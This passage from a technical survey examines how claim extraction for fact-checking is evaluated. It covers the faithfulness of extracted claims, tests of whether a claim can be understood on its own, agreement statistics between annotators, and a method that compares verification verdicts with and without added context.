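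To choose a verifier, they drew 20 claims from each extractor and labelled all 80 by hand without looking at the models' verdicts. When an NLI model received only the source sentence, its verdicts differed from the hand labels on 32 claims. Adding the context and the question to its premise reduced that number to 12. The longer premise often exceeded the model's 512-token limit, so the program had to cut some of it, and the model also performed poorly on claims that combined details from several places. GPT-4o, prompted as a judge with the sentence, context and question, gave verdicts that differed from the hand labels on only 5 claims.

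They then used the GPT-4o judge on 70,329 claims, after removing duplicates and fragments. The last column of the table follows from their figures:

| Extractor | Sentences that yielded a claim | Claims judged | Entailed | Unfaithful claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 58.3% | 12,406 | 99.0% | 0.3 |
| DnD | 96.5% | 27,717 | 89.1% | 7.6 |
| SAFE | 98.7% | 22,786 | 96.6% | 2.0 |
| VeriScore | 40.4% | 7,420 | 99.2% | 0.15 |

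All the differences were statistically significant except the one between Claimify and VeriScore. The two extractors with the highest rates were also the most selective. Human annotators found a factual claim in 63% of the sentences, so DnD and SAFE must have produced claims from many sentences that had none, such as advice and opinion. This may partly explain their lower rates. VeriScore produced few claims, which suggests poor coverage.

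The premise differed across the four extractors because Metropolitansky and Larson gave the judge whatever context each extractor had received, so that none would be penalised for using text the judge lacked. VeriScore's context was three sentences before the source sentence and one after it, DnD's was the paragraph, and SAFE's was the whole answer. The size of the premise does not explain the ranking. A larger premise offers more chances of finding support, but VeriScore had the highest rate with only a few sentences.

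The judge's five mistakes matter more for the exact percentages. It wrongly rejected two claims that combined details from several sentences, and it wrongly accepted three:

- One claim called the Curiosity rover NASA's. This is true, but the answer never said so.
- Another placed the Eiffel Tower's critics at the 1889 World's Fair, when the answer said only that critics disliked the tower.
- In the third, the extractor had misread "these technologies". The phrase referred to digital health tools such as mobile health apps, but the claim applied it to a whole list of medical advances, from brain mapping to smart pills.

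The judge missed three errors in 80 claims, or nearly 4%, which is several times the 1% of Claimify's claims that it rejected. The sample is too small to show which extractors benefited from the missed errors, and GPT-4o was also judging claims it had written itself. Claimify's 99% is therefore safer to read as "very high" than as an exact figure. DnD's deficit of ten percentage points is too large to dismiss for the same reasons.

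### An earlier range of 86% to 98%

Metropolitansky and Larson say their results align with those of Wanner and colleagues, whose seven extraction methods had average support rates from 86.0% to 98.1%. The ranges are similar, but the two studies measured different things. Wanner and colleagues used machine-written biographies, a small Llama-based judge, and the original sentence alone as the premise. A single sentence was a reasonable premise for their methods, which only split sentences, but it would have been a poor one for DnD or SAFE, which also try to make claims self-contained.

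The lowest rate, 86.0%, came from a method that took fragments from a grammatical analysis of the sentence and had an LLM turn them into full sentences. The method produced "The bachelor possessed a master's degree" from a sentence about John Nash's degrees. The six methods that prompted an LLM directly scored between 93.9% and 98.1%.

Their main measure, DecompScore, is the number of supported claims per biography, not the percentage. As a check, they counted the claims that an NLI model accepted, and the two counts had a correlation of 0.998. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because when nearly all claims pass, both counts mainly follow the total number of claims and can correlate strongly even if the two judges reject different ones.

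Wanner and colleagues also recommend deleting any claim that its source sentence doesn't support, so that the extractor's errors don't count against the text. Doing so raised the biographies' factuality scores in 80 of 84 combinations of writing model and extraction method. This is good advice for extractors that only split sentences. But if the extractor also adds context, a filter that checks claims against only the source sentence would delete the correct Plankalkül claim and keep "It was not implemented until 1998."

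### What an entailed claim can still get wrong

A claim can omit many details and still be entailed by its source, which is why the Miller claim passes when the judge reads it with its source. Other omissions break entailment. If a text says that critics consider a tower ugly, it does not entail that the tower is ugly. Metropolitansky and Larson applied this strictly when they checked a list of facts from one answer. They ruled that the phrase "Einstein's recognition that light always travels at a constant speed" did not entail that light always travels at a constant speed, because the extracted fact turned one person's view into a general fact. Other readers might disagree, since people normally speak of "recognising" only what is true.

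Detecting information that is missing from the whole list of claims requires a test in the opposite direction, from the claims to the source. *DecMetrics* (2025) computes a completeness score by merging the claims and using an NLI model to estimate whether they cover the original.

Adding context to the premise also has a drawback, because the judge can use that context to interpret a vague claim. "It was not implemented until 1998" passes with either premise, and the verdict doesn't show that the judge had to infer what "it" meant. The *MiniCheck* experiments suggest that verifiers do this often. GPT-4 rewrote the claims in seven datasets to make them self-contained, changing 11% to 57% of them, depending on the dataset. GPT-4's average accuracy as a verifier stayed at 75.3%, and the best MiniCheck model's fell by 0.6 points. Rewriting probably didn't help because the verifiers could already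 infer the missing references from the document.

Vague claims were common in the benchmark that Seo and colleagues cleaned. Before testing any verifier, they showed an LLM each statement without its document and discarded those it classified as ambiguous or unverifiable, such as "This is not considered overpopulation." This removed about 42% of the examples, all of which already had a label for whether the document supported them.

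## Testing whether a claim can be understood alone

A test of self-containment must determine what a claim would mean to someone who doesn't have the source text. Researchers have tried human annotators, models that rewrite sentences, and LLM judges. Many published scores come from Wikipedia and similar prose, where nearly every claim passes, so it is hard to tell a good test from a poor one.

### How people judged Wikipedia sentences

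Choi and colleagues turned their definition of decontextualization into a two-step task. An annotator saw one sentence marked in a full Wikipedia page and first decided whether editing could make it stand alone. If so, the annotator deleted, added or swapped words, mostly using phrases copied from the page.

Infeasible sentences were often part of a story or relied heavily on the few sentences before them. One, from an article on temperature, begins "The metals' ratios are even greater". Replacing a word or two can't fix it, because the reader needs the whole preceding comparison between melting ice and warming water.

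The edits to feasible sentences fell into six groups:

| Edit | Example |
|---|---|
| Replace a pronoun or vague phrase | "The copper statue" becomes "The Statue of Liberty" |
| Complete a name | "Meg" becomes "Megan 'Meg' Griffin" |
| Remove a discourse marker | A sentence about Alaska loses its opening "For instance" |
| Narrow a noun phrase | "All fights" becomes "all fights in the Ultimate Fighting Championship" |
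| Add scope to the whole sentence | A sentence about a film's prize gains "at the 2018 Cannes Film Festival" |
| Add background | "Charles Darwin" becomes "Charles Darwin, an English naturalist and biologist" |

Background helps the reader but is optional, because the sentence already has a clear meaning without it. Choi and colleagues found such additions in 10% of the 200 examples they analysed by hand.

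Of the 11,290 training sentences from Choi and colleagues, 31% needed no edit, annotators could fix another 60%, and 9% could not feasibly be made to stand alone. In a development set where five people annotated each sentence, the shares were 21%, 67% and 12%, possibly because the annotation software had changed. These figures do not describe text in general, because Choi and colleagues left out plot summaries and designed their selection so that about 90% of the sentences would be fixable with simple edits.

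### Why careful annotators disagree

Agreement on feasibility was modest, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.30 for crowd workers and 0.51 for experts. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among several raters, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The crowd workers' answers matched 85% of the time, but much of that agreement could be chance. Two people who each answered "feasible" at random 88% of the time would agree on 79% of sentences (0.88² + 0.12²). The workers' 85% is only about 0.3 of the way from 79% to 100%, which is why their agreement score is 0.30. A program that always answered "feasible" would match the workers 88% of the time, more often than they matched one another.

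Much of the disagreement between annotators is about how much a reader already knows. In one sentence, "the competition" took place at a garden in Georgia in March 2013. One annotator replaced the phrase with the programme's name, the American Baking Competition, and another also added that it was a reality television series. Both versions are valid, but the second annotator assumed the reader knew less.

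Annotators also disagreed about when a sentence depends too much on the surrounding story to be made self-contained. One example, from an article on the constellation Gemini, was a sentence about Pollux begging Zeus to make the dead Castor immortal. Two annotators thought adding "In Greek mythology" was enough, while others marked the sentence infeasible.

Annotators also disagreed about which sentences needed editing. For 38% of the development sentences that most annotators considered fixable, at least one person had changed nothing. Only about a third of edits matched an edit by someone else. Carelessness explains some of this, since a few crowd workers interpreted "stand alone" loosely and tried to rewrite everything. But when four of the researchers reviewed 100 crowd annotations, they judged 89% sufficiently and correctly decontextualized, so most of the variation was among acceptable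 answers.

People may find it easier to judge a finished sentence than to decide whether one is fixable. In *Get the Gist?*, Kane and Schubert (2023) prompted GPT-3.5 to rewrite sentences from the same dataset, then each graded 100 pairs of machine and human rewrites. Their kappas for whether a rewrite was valid were 0.76 and 0.68. They were the only two graders, and both had worked on the system. Still, judging a finished sentence is closer to what a fact-checker has to do with an extracted claim.

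### Using a rewriting model as the test

Choi and colleagues also trained versions of T5, a text-to-text language model, to do the rewriting. Each model receives the page title, the section titles and the paragraph, and returns one of three labels (edit unnecessary, feasible or infeasible), followed by the sentence. Expert graders considered 67.5% of the largest version's rewrites sufficient and correct, compared with 78.5% of the human ones. The model rarely invented context, but more often left something unclear, especially a name other than the page's main subject.

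Ullrich and colleagues made a test out of such a model. If a claim already stands alone, a rewriter should have nothing to change. For a document d and a claim c, their score is:

D(d,c) = 1 if T5(d,c) = c, and 0 otherwise

Given a passage about Mother Teresa, the model should return "Mother Teresa lived in Ireland" unchanged, for a score of 1. It should replace the pronoun in "She lived in Ireland", so this claim would score 0.

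The test is one of the automatic metrics that Ullrich and colleagues built for claim extraction. Others use a grammar-correction model to measure fluency and AlignScore to measure faithfulness. Two more compare the extracted claims with claims written by people. Focus is the share of the extracted information that also appears in the human claims, and coverage is the share of the human claims' information that the extractor captured.

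Ullrich and colleagues ran the metrics on FEVERFact, a dataset of 17,000 claims and 4,400 Wikipedia sentences, with each sentence accompanied by its neighbours and page title. The claims came from an older fact-checking dataset, FEVER, but the file linking them to their source sentences was lost. For each group of claims, they therefore used an NLI model to find the sentence in the article that entailed the most claims. In a manual check of 89 of these sentences, 94.4% could have been the source of every claim in their group.

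Comparing the output with the input word for word can penalize a claim that was already clear, because the rewriter learned from annotators who sometimes added optional background. For example, if it turns "Charles Darwin" into "Charles Darwin, an English naturalist and biologist", the claim scores 0.

The test can also pass a claim that can't be understood alone. The rewriter may overlook a problem and return the claim unchanged. Choi and colleagues also trained the model to return a sentence unedited when the right label was "infeasible". The formula compares only the sentences, so a claim that depends too heavily on its context to repair would pass unless the program also checks the label.

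A score based on how many sentences the rewriter leaves unchanged also depends on the rewriter. On the raw sentences (not extracted claims) in Choi and colleagues' test set, human rewriters left about 23% unchanged and the largest T5 model left 39%. On a sample of 1,000 sentences from the same set, Kane and Schubert's GPT-3.5 system left 9% unchanged, even though it could stop early if a sentence was already clear.

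### Automatic scores against human grades

Ullrich and colleagues compared their metrics with human grades for five extractors. The automatic scores cover all 444 test passages. The human grades cover 1,110 claims from 40 of those passages. The graders used a scale adapted from Wright and colleagues and did not know which system had written each claim.

| Extractor | Self-contained, automatic | Self-contained, human | Faithful, automatic | Faithful, human |
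|---|---|---|---|---|
| QACG | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Small T5, one claim at a time | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Small T5, all claims at once | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

Every system scored 12 to 21 points lower on the automatic rewriting test than with the human graders. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.77 on the test and 0.96 with the graders. If both averages hold for the same claims, at least 19% of its claims failed the test even though the graders accepted them. The small T5 that wrote all its claims at once ranked first on the test but fourth with the graders.

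AlignScore erred in the other direction, giving every system a higher faithfulness score than people did, partly because the human grading was strict. Because of these two errors, the automatic scores showed all five extractors doing better at faithfulness than at self-containment, while the human grades showed the reverse.

QACG, an older extractor, scored 0.91 for self-containment and 0.76 for faithfulness in human grading, nearly the same gap as the small T5 that wrote one claim at a time. The gap is plausible given how QACG works. It picks a named entity from the text, has one model write a question with that entity as the answer, and has another turn the question and answer into a statement. This tends to produce complete sentences with names in them, but a mistake at any step ends up in the claim.

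### When almost every claim passes

To validate the rewriting test, Ullrich and colleagues compared its results with human grades and report an F1 of 0.86. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision here is the share of claims passed by the test that people also passed, and recall is the share of claims passed by people that the test also passed. They treat F1 values above 0.80 as a sign that their metrics are sound.

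A figure of 0.86 means little without the base rate. Their graders passed 91% of claims on decontextualization. Consider a "test" that never reads the claim and always answers yes. Its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.91, so:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 2(0.91) / 1.91 ≈ 0.95

Passing every claim therefore scores higher than the rewriting model, assuming the published F1 is for the class of passing claims. Elsewhere in the same paper, the pass rate is above 94%, which would raise the score for passing every claim to about 0.97.

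The model does not do much better than chance either. Its average pass rate across the five extractors was about 78%, and a test that passed 78% of claims at random would have an F1 of 0.84. The model's F1 of 0.86 and its pass rate together suggest that it accepted about 80% of the self-contained claims and rejected roughly 40% of the others. This estimate is rough, because the 78% comes from the full test set and rounding can shift the result by several points, but the model probably missed more than half of the claims that were not self-contained.

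Balanced accuracy would have exposed the problem, because a test that passes every claim scores 50% on it. An F1 score computed for the failing claims would have exposed it too.

### Agreement of zero, or 0.85

The same imbalance affects the human grades. Ullrich and colleagues had answers from at least two people for about 23% of the graded claims. On decontextualization, Krippendorff's alpha was -0.01, which means agreement was no better than chance, but Gwet's AC1, which also corrects for chance, was 0.85.

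An invented example shows how both can be right. Two graders each read the same 200 claims and fail 14, but their failures overlap on only one claim. They agree on 174 of the 200 claims, or 87%, because both passed 173 and both failed one.

Alpha estimates chance agreement from how often each answer occurs. Two people who passed 93% of claims at random would agree on 0.93² + 0.07², or 87%. The graders did no better, so alpha is about 0. AC1 estimates chance agreement for two categories as 2(0.93)(0.07), or 13%, which gives:

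AC1 = (0.87 − 0.13) / (1 − 0.13) ≈ 0.85

The two published coefficients together imply that the real graders also agreed about 87% of the time. The paper's table lists 97% for decontextualization and 87% for atomicity, so those two figures may be swapped.

Ullrich and colleagues consider alpha unsuitable for such lopsided data and conclude from AC1 that the grading was reliable. That is reasonable for the average scores in the table, because two graders who both pass about 93% of claims will produce similar averages even if they fail different ones. But a test of self-containment is meant to find the failures, and alpha provides no evidence that the graders agreed on which claims those were. No automatic test can closely match labels that lack this agreement, so some of the rewriting model's apparent errors may be noise in the grades.

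Annotators can agree on whether a claim is self-contained when failures are more common. Three annotators working for Wright and colleagues reached an alpha of 0.65 for decontextualization on 236 biomedical claims. In that study, 56% of one extractor's claims passed, as did 84% of the other's.

### What an LLM judge looks for

An LLM judge avoids the problem of optional edits because it can ask whether anything essential is missing. Liu and colleagues give their judge the claim and the source text, with instructions in three steps:

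1. Read only the claim and list any words that point to something outside it. These include pronouns, phrases such as "the study", relative times such as "next year", and comparisons such as "other conferences".
2. Check whether the source text settles what each of those words refers to.
3. Fail the claim if the source has the answer and the claim leaves it out. Otherwise, pass it.

Under the last rule, a claim passes if its source is equally vague. That is fair to the extractor, which can't supply a name that the text never gives. But a passing claim may still be impossible to check. For example, "The sponsor apologised" would pass if the source never identified the sponsor.

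The list of words also limits what the judge can find. The claim that Miller "has been described as an architect" would probably pass, and so would the triple that gives France's population without a year. This may be why RefChecker, the source of that triple, did so well. On biographies, the two judges passed 98.4% and 97.7% of its claims, slightly more than they passed from the extractor that Liu and colleagues designed to keep qualifiers attached.

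A prompt in *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) covers part of this gap. It separates medical statements that a domain expert could assess without the original study from those that require it. The prompt rejects phrases such as "our findings" and "the cohort", as well as quantities that make sense only relative to the study. For example, "Risk was reduced by 34%" fails because it identifies neither the patients nor the comparison group. A judge looking only for unresolved words could easily pass this statement because it contains no pronoun.

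Few studies have checked such judges against people on this criterion, so it is less clear how far to trust them. Liu and colleagues used two LLMs from different families and found only moderate agreement between them. They use the results to compare extractors, not to replace human labels. *LemmaBench* (2026) checks a judge directly in mathematics. The judge decides whether a lemma is self-contained when combined with definitions and assumptions collected from the paper. Mathematicians confirmed that between 75.5% and 96.5% of the lemmas it passed were self-contained, depending on how the system collected the context.

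Other evaluations do not score decontextualization separately. In *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), annotators graded claims from 1 (the text does not support the claim) to 5 (the text fully supports the claim, and the claim is decontextualized). Two annotators' grades had a correlation of 0.74, and an LLM judge's grades had a correlation of 0.6 with people's. However, a claim could get a 3 because it is clear but only partly supported, or because it is well supported but has an unresolved pronoun, and these problems need different repairs. The judge in *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) compares claims with good reference claims and has no separate check for decontextualization. The results from peer reviews suggest that this is risky, since many claims there matched a reference claim and still could not be understood alone.

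### Peer reviews and other difficult text

Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues tested three claim extractors, using o4-mini to judge whether each claim was self-contained. It rated 52% of Qwen3-4B's claims as self-contained, compared with 36% of Fenice's and 33% of Gemma's.

The middle column of the table with these scores is for fluency, although the accompanying text would lead a reader to expect faithfulness. Qwen3-4B's score of 0.927 in that column is therefore not evidence of faithfulness.

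Peer reviews contain many phrases that depend on the paper under review. Two of the claims that Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues use to illustrate their labels are "The authors evaluate on CIFAR-100" and "No ablation study is provided", neither of which identifies the paper. The extraction prompt may also have contributed, because it requires claims to be atomic, verifiable and specific but not self-contained. The judge could also have been too strict. The researchers had people check two of their other automated judgements but report no such check for this one.

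A low score may also matter less in this system than elsewhere. The verifier always receives the manuscript, or passages from it, so it can identify which authors the claim is about. The same claim would be useless as a web search. Whether a claim is self-contained depends on what else the next component receives, so a judge given only the claim applies a stricter standard than this verifier needs.

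Across studies, the scores vary widely with the kind of text:

| Text | Who judged | Share of claims judged self-contained |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages | People | 91% to 96% |
| LLM-written biographies and long answers | Two LLM judges | 91% to 99% |
| Biomedical sentences that cite other papers | People | 56% and 84% |
| Peer reviews | One LLM judge | 33% to 52% |

The table doesn't isolate the effect of the text, because the extractors, judges and instructions all differ between rows. For example, the extraction prompt for the second row included an instruction to resolve pronouns and vague phrases. The closest thing to a controlled comparison involves QACG, whose method Wright and colleagues adapted for biomedical text. In that version, 56% of claims passed, compared with 91% on Wikipedia under a similar grading scale. But the biomedical version also differed in that it was given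 only one sentence at a time. The extractor that reached 84% was given the sentences before and after as well, and was trained on claims written by experts.

The differences are still in the expected direction. In a pilot study, Choi and colleagues found news and literary writing much harder to decontextualize than encyclopedia articles, and they expected social media posts to be difficult because of their specific social setting. Within Wikipedia, crowd workers had more trouble with medical and mathematical articles than with popular history and culture. Encyclopedia articles are written for strangers and usually name their subject, whereas reviewers write for people who have the paper open.

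A score of 95% on Wikipedia therefore doesn't reliably predict how well an extractor will do on court filings or clinical notes. Wikipedia text is also poorly suited to validating the tests, since a sample of 100 claims may contain only five to ten failures. Difficult text, where failures are common and people can agree on them, would give a much better estimate of the share of failures a test catches.

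## Testing whether missing context would change the verdict

Metropolitansky and Larson propose running a fact-checking system on a claim with and without the missing context and comparing the verdicts. They consider missing context a problem only if adding it would change the verdict from true to false or from false to true. They object to tests in which a person or a model reads a claim and decides whether it has enough context. They argue that such judgements are subjective, hard to make consistently and a poor guide to how well the claim will work in a fact-checking system.

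They give examples of a claim that reads well but fails and a claim that reads badly but works. The first, "John Smith supports government regulations", comes from a sentence about an episode of Jane Doe's podcast on electric vehicles, in which Doe's free-market views clashed with Smith's support for regulation. The claim seems complete, so nobody would notice the missing context until the system had run. A search might find Smith opposing regulation of AI or healthcare, and the system would then call the claim false, even though this evidence doesn't contradict the source sentence.

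The other claim is that "the court" helped secure Bush's presidency through a split decision to halt the Florida recount. This description fits only the US Supreme Court's decision in *Bush v. Gore*, so a search should find the right case, even though anyone looking for undefined phrases would object to "the court".

Choi and colleagues, among others, proposed earlier that decontextualized text be judged by how well it works in a search. Metropolitansky and Larson consider this insufficient for fact-checking, because retrieval is only one step toward a verdict. Context can change the verdict by changing which evidence the search retrieves, or by changing what the same evidence shows about the claim.

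### Two searches and up to three checks

The procedure compares a claim, C, with a version that contains as much context as possible, Cmax:

1. **Write Cmax.** An LLM receives C, the user's question, the source sentence, the five sentences before it and the other claims from the same sentence. It considers what someone who read C alone would ask, then adds any answers that the text clearly gives. If there is nothing to add, Cmax equals C and the test stops.
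2. **Search twice.** The system looks for evidence on C and on Cmax separately. The two sets of results are E_C and E_max.
3. **Check support.** A verifier decides whether E_C supports C and whether E_max supports Cmax. If E_C supports C, the verifier also decides whether E_C supports Cmax.

One worked example in the LLM's prompt is "She plans to speak at other conferences next year." Its Cmax identifies the speaker as Jane Doe and the year as 2023, and it excludes two conferences that the other claims cover.

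Cmax has to entail C, because it is meant to say everything C says and more. Evidence that is too weak to support C therefore can't support Cmax, which is why the last check is unnecessary when E_C doesn't support C. The procedure has seven possible outcomes. The last column gives their shares for the extractor Claimify with Google as the search engine:

| Outcome | Does E_C support C? | Does E_max support Cmax? | Does E_C support Cmax? | Rating | Share |
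|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No search, because C equals Cmax | – | – | Desirable | 16.3% |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Desirable | 47.6% |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Undesirable | 7.9% |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Desirable | 5.8% |
| 5 | Yes | No | No | Undesirable | 6.5% |
| 6 | No | Yes | – | Undesirable | 5.0% |
| 7 | No | No | – | Desirable | 10.8% |

Outcomes 5 and 6 are undesirable because the verdicts on C and Cmax differ. The verdicts also differ in outcome 4, but there the search for C found evidence for both versions and the search for Cmax didn't, so Metropolitansky and Larson regard C as the better claim. In outcome 3 the verdicts agree, but the evidence found for C doesn't support Cmax. The Miller claim would fall under outcome 3 if the search for C found only the building architect.

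### One claim, three outcomes

For the John Smith claim, Cmax adds that he supports regulation in the latest episode of Jane Doe's podcast on electric vehicles. The next step depends on the search results, as three invented cases show.

In the first, the search for C finds an interview in which Smith opposes rules for AI, and the search for Cmax finds a transcript of the episode. E_C does not support C, but E_max supports Cmax. This is outcome 6, which indicates the problem the test was designed to detect.

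In the second case, the search for C finds a speech in which Smith backs stricter banking rules. E_C now supports C, and the transcript still supports Cmax. Smith does not mention the podcast in the speech, so E_C does not support Cmax, and the result is outcome 3.

In the third, the search for C finds the AI interview again, but no search result mentions the podcast episode. Neither version is supported, so this is outcome 7, which counts as desirable even though the system rejected the claim for exactly the reason that worried Metropolitansky and Larson. This can happen because "not supported" covers both claims that the evidence contradicts and claims for which the search found nothing.

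The Florida recount claim is simpler. If both searches find *Bush v. Gore*, E_C supports both versions and the result is outcome 2.

### Small differences between extractors

Metropolitansky and Larson applied the test to the four extractors they had run on BingCheck, again using GPT-4o. They excluded claims that the source text didn't entail and claims from sentences without factual content, leaving 49,791 claims. For the Google searches, an LLM wrote five queries per claim, refining them as it went, and kept the top three results for each query. For Bing, it wrote one query per claim and kept the top three results.

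In the table below, the last two columns add outcomes 5 and 6, the undesirable cases in which the verdicts on C and Cmax differ:

| Extractor | Claims | Outcome 1 | Desirable, Google | Desirable, Bing | Outcomes 5 and 6, Google | Outcomes 5 and 6, Bing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 11,350 | 16.3% | 80.6% | 80.5% | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| DnD | 16,263 | 12.9% | 78.4% | 78.6% | 13.0% | 13.5% |
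| SAFE | 15,020 | 10.4% | 78.2% | 78.7% | 12.5% | 13.0% |
| VeriScore | 7,158 | 13.2% | 78.3% | 79.3% | 11.9% | 12.6% |

Claimify had the highest share of desirable outcomes with both search engines. Its lead was statistically significant except over VeriScore with Bing (p = 0.159). But with samples this large, even a gap of two percentage points is statistically significant, and Claimify's lead shrinks under closer analysis.

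Part of the lead comes from outcome 1, which involves no search. Among the claims that were searched, the desirable share was about 77% for Claimify and 75% to 76% for the others, whichever search engine was used. The lead in outcome 1 may reflect Claimify leaving out less context. But an LLM decides that C equals Cmax by reading the claim and looking for unanswered questions, which is close to the kind of judgement the test was supposed to replace.

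Claimify's lead over VeriScore nearly disappears if only outcomes 5 and 6 count as failures, shrinking to 0.4 points with Google and 0.1 with Bing. This count is arguably the fairest measure of the original idea, since outcome 3 leaves the verdict unchanged.

The gaps were wider with other models from the same period. With Mistral Large in place of GPT-4o and Bing as the search engine, Claimify scored 80.3%, VeriScore 79.2%, SAFE 74.6% and DnD 73.8%. With DeepSeek-V3, Claimify scored 81.6% and the others scored between 76.6% and 79.3%. The test can distinguish between extractors, at least when the differences are large.

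Removing the Claimify stage that deals with ambiguous wording made no significant difference on this test. The desirable share was 80.9% without that stage and 80.5% for the full system. The final stage of Claimify also adds context, so it may have made up for the loss, or the test may be too noisy to detect a moderate change in how self-contained the claims are.

### When the verdict changes for another reason

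A different verdict on Cmax doesn't prove that C lacked context. If Cmax entails C, any evidence that supports Cmax also supports C. The podcast transcript would then have supported the short claim too, if the first search had found it. So in outcome 6, either the search for C missed something, the verifier made a mistake, or Cmax doesn't entail C. The last explanation fits the John Smith claim best, because people would read it as a statement about his general views, and one podcast appearance doesn't establish those. Checking whether E_max supports C would help to distinguish a poor search from a change in meaning, but the procedure doesn't include that check.

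Verifier errors alone could produce many of the mismatches. Among claims that went through a search, outcomes 5 and 6 made up 14% to 15%, depending on the extractor and search engine. If context never mattered but the verifier was wrong 8% of the time, independently for C and Cmax, the two verdicts would differ for 2 × 0.08 × 0.92, or about 15%, of claims. In practice, the verifier would often make the same error on two similar claims, so errors probably cause fewer mismatches than this. A control, such as comparing each claim with a paraphrase that adds no context, would show how many mismatches come from verifier errors, but the published results don't include one.

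The wording of the search query is another source of noise. In *JointCQ*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a model that writes a claim and a matching search query together. When they searched with the claims instead of these queries, the F1 score for detecting false content fell by 4.82 points, although the claims were the same. In Metropolitansky and Larson's test, an LLM writes separate queries for C and Cmax, so a verdict can change because one query is better.

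Evidence can lack context too. The verifier received only search-result snippets, not the full pages. A snippet reading "Smith backed the new rules" could support or undermine the podcast claim, depending on which rules the page was about. *VeriTrail* (2025) avoids giving its verifier isolated evidence sentences because they may be ambiguous out of context.

Metropolitansky and Larson address some of these concerns. They ran the test with two search set-ups, and each extractor's desirable share differed by at most one point between them. This is good evidence that the averages are stable, but it doesn't show that the same claims failed both times. They chose SAFE's prompt for the verifier because its verdicts had agreed strongly with those of human annotators. They also added an instruction to reject a statement if any part of it lacked support, and found that this helped with long statements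 such as Cmax.

### How much context is the maximum?

The test also depends on a good Cmax. Metropolitansky and Larson reviewed 80 outputs, 20 per extractor, and judged 76 of them valid. They counted a Cmax as valid if it followed from the question, context and claim and included all the relevant context. Their criteria didn't include the reverse condition, that Cmax entails C, even though the procedure relies on it.

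In three of the four errors, the LLM added outside knowledge. It spelled out the abbreviation EVSE, described conventional vehicles as having internal combustion engines, and turned a claim about traditional African drums into one about six named kinds of drum, only one of which the question mentioned. In the fourth, it left "Feature writing is a new category added to the Pulitzer Prize" without explaining that "new" meant after the prize began in 1917. Metropolitansky and Larson suggest checking that the text entails each Cmax and generating a new one if it doesn't.

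They concede that a claim rarely has a single correct Cmax, but argue that adding as much context as possible is less subjective than deciding how much is sufficient. They also point out that anyone can repeat the test with different versions of Cmax, though their own results use one version per claim.

The choice matters because the evidence has to support every added detail. In the Franklin example, "Rosalind Franklin worked at King's College London" is true and clear. If Cmax described her as a chemist who won a Nobel Prize in 1962, as the answer does, the evidence would support C but not Cmax. This would be outcome 5, so the extractor would lose credit for leaving out a false detail.

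Harmless details in Cmax can also lead to outcome 3. For example, a search result about drums in general might support "Traditional African drums are played with bare hands" without mentioning all six kinds in the faulty Cmax. Outcome 3 therefore covers both evidence about the wrong person, as in the Miller case, and good evidence about the right subject that omits a detail. Only the first is a right verdict with a wrong rationale, and the 7% to 10% of claims with this outcome include an unknown mixture of the two.

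### Passing without evidence

Outcome 7 accounts for 8% to 11% of claims, and very vague claims can pass this way. For example, "She left after three weeks", from the Ruiz text, would pass if the web contained nothing about Ana Ruiz or the Delta trial, because neither version of the claim would have support and the verdicts would match.

Metropolitansky and Larson chose BingCheck partly to reduce this risk. Its answers came from web search results, so they expected relevant evidence to exist for many of the claims. Outcome 7 claims don't explain their ranking. Without them, Claimify's desirable share with Google is about 78%, compared with about 76% for each of the others. The problem would be worse for claims from private records or obscure documents, because most searches would find nothing and most claims would pass.

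A claim can also pass because its source is incomplete, as can happen with the judge Liu and colleagues used. Metropolitansky and Larson mention the sentence "The unemployment rate decreased in California", which gives no time period. If the rest of the text doesn't give one either, Cmax can't include one, so C equals Cmax and the claim counts as desirable under outcome 1.

### Later work keeps the criteria and drops the test

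No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have rerun the full procedure. Xu and colleagues used Metropolitansky and Larson's three criteria (entailment, coverage and decontextualization) to filter training data, but went back to defining a decontextualized claim as one that is understandable alone. They showed an LLM each claim without its context and had it judge whether the claim met that definition. They say they did this because they write a separate search query for each claim, whereas the earlier framework uses the claims as queries. This misreads Metropolitansky and Larson, who have an LLM write the queries in both of their search set-ups.

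Liu and colleagues also cite the framework, but their judges never compare verdicts. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* describes the framework as rigorous and multi-stage, then proposes a simpler evaluation.

A likely reason is that the test takes a lot of time and computation. With the Google set-up, a single claim can require ten search queries and three verdicts, on top of writing Cmax, whereas a judge that only reads the claim needs one call to a model. Metropolitansky and Larson needed about 10 hours to run all the methods they compared and about 145 hours to evaluate the results, although the 145 hours include their tests of entailment and coverage.

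*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) also judges claims by their effect on verdicts, and uses the result to train a small extractor. The extractor splits a sentence labelled as supported or not into claims, and a verifier checks them against retrieved evidence. The extractor receives a higher reward if the combined verdict matches the label. An LLM judge determines another part of the reward by checking the claims for explicit references and necessary qualifiers, among other things.

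Unlike Cmax, known labels show which verdict is right. Under outcome 2, the verdicts on C and Cmax agree, but both could be wrong. The disadvantage of using labels is that a correct verdict may have little to do with context. It could also come from splitting the sentence at a level of detail that suits the verifier, which is what Magomere and colleagues mainly intended this part of the reward to encourage. Training raised the extractor's macro F1 from about 69.2 to 71.75, averaged over six test settings, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the gain came from claims that were easier to understand alone.

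## How rewriting a claim to stand alone can change what it says

Adding context can damage a claim in two ways, one of which is to make it unfaithful by adding something that isn't in the source text. For example, the Ruiz text contains the sentence "She left after three weeks". A rewriter that changes this to "Ana Ruiz, a patient in the Delta drug trial, left after three weeks" is guessing that she was a patient, because she could have joined as a doctor. When Metropolitansky and Larson reviewed claims that the source text didn't entail, the most common faults were outside knowledge and invalid inferences.

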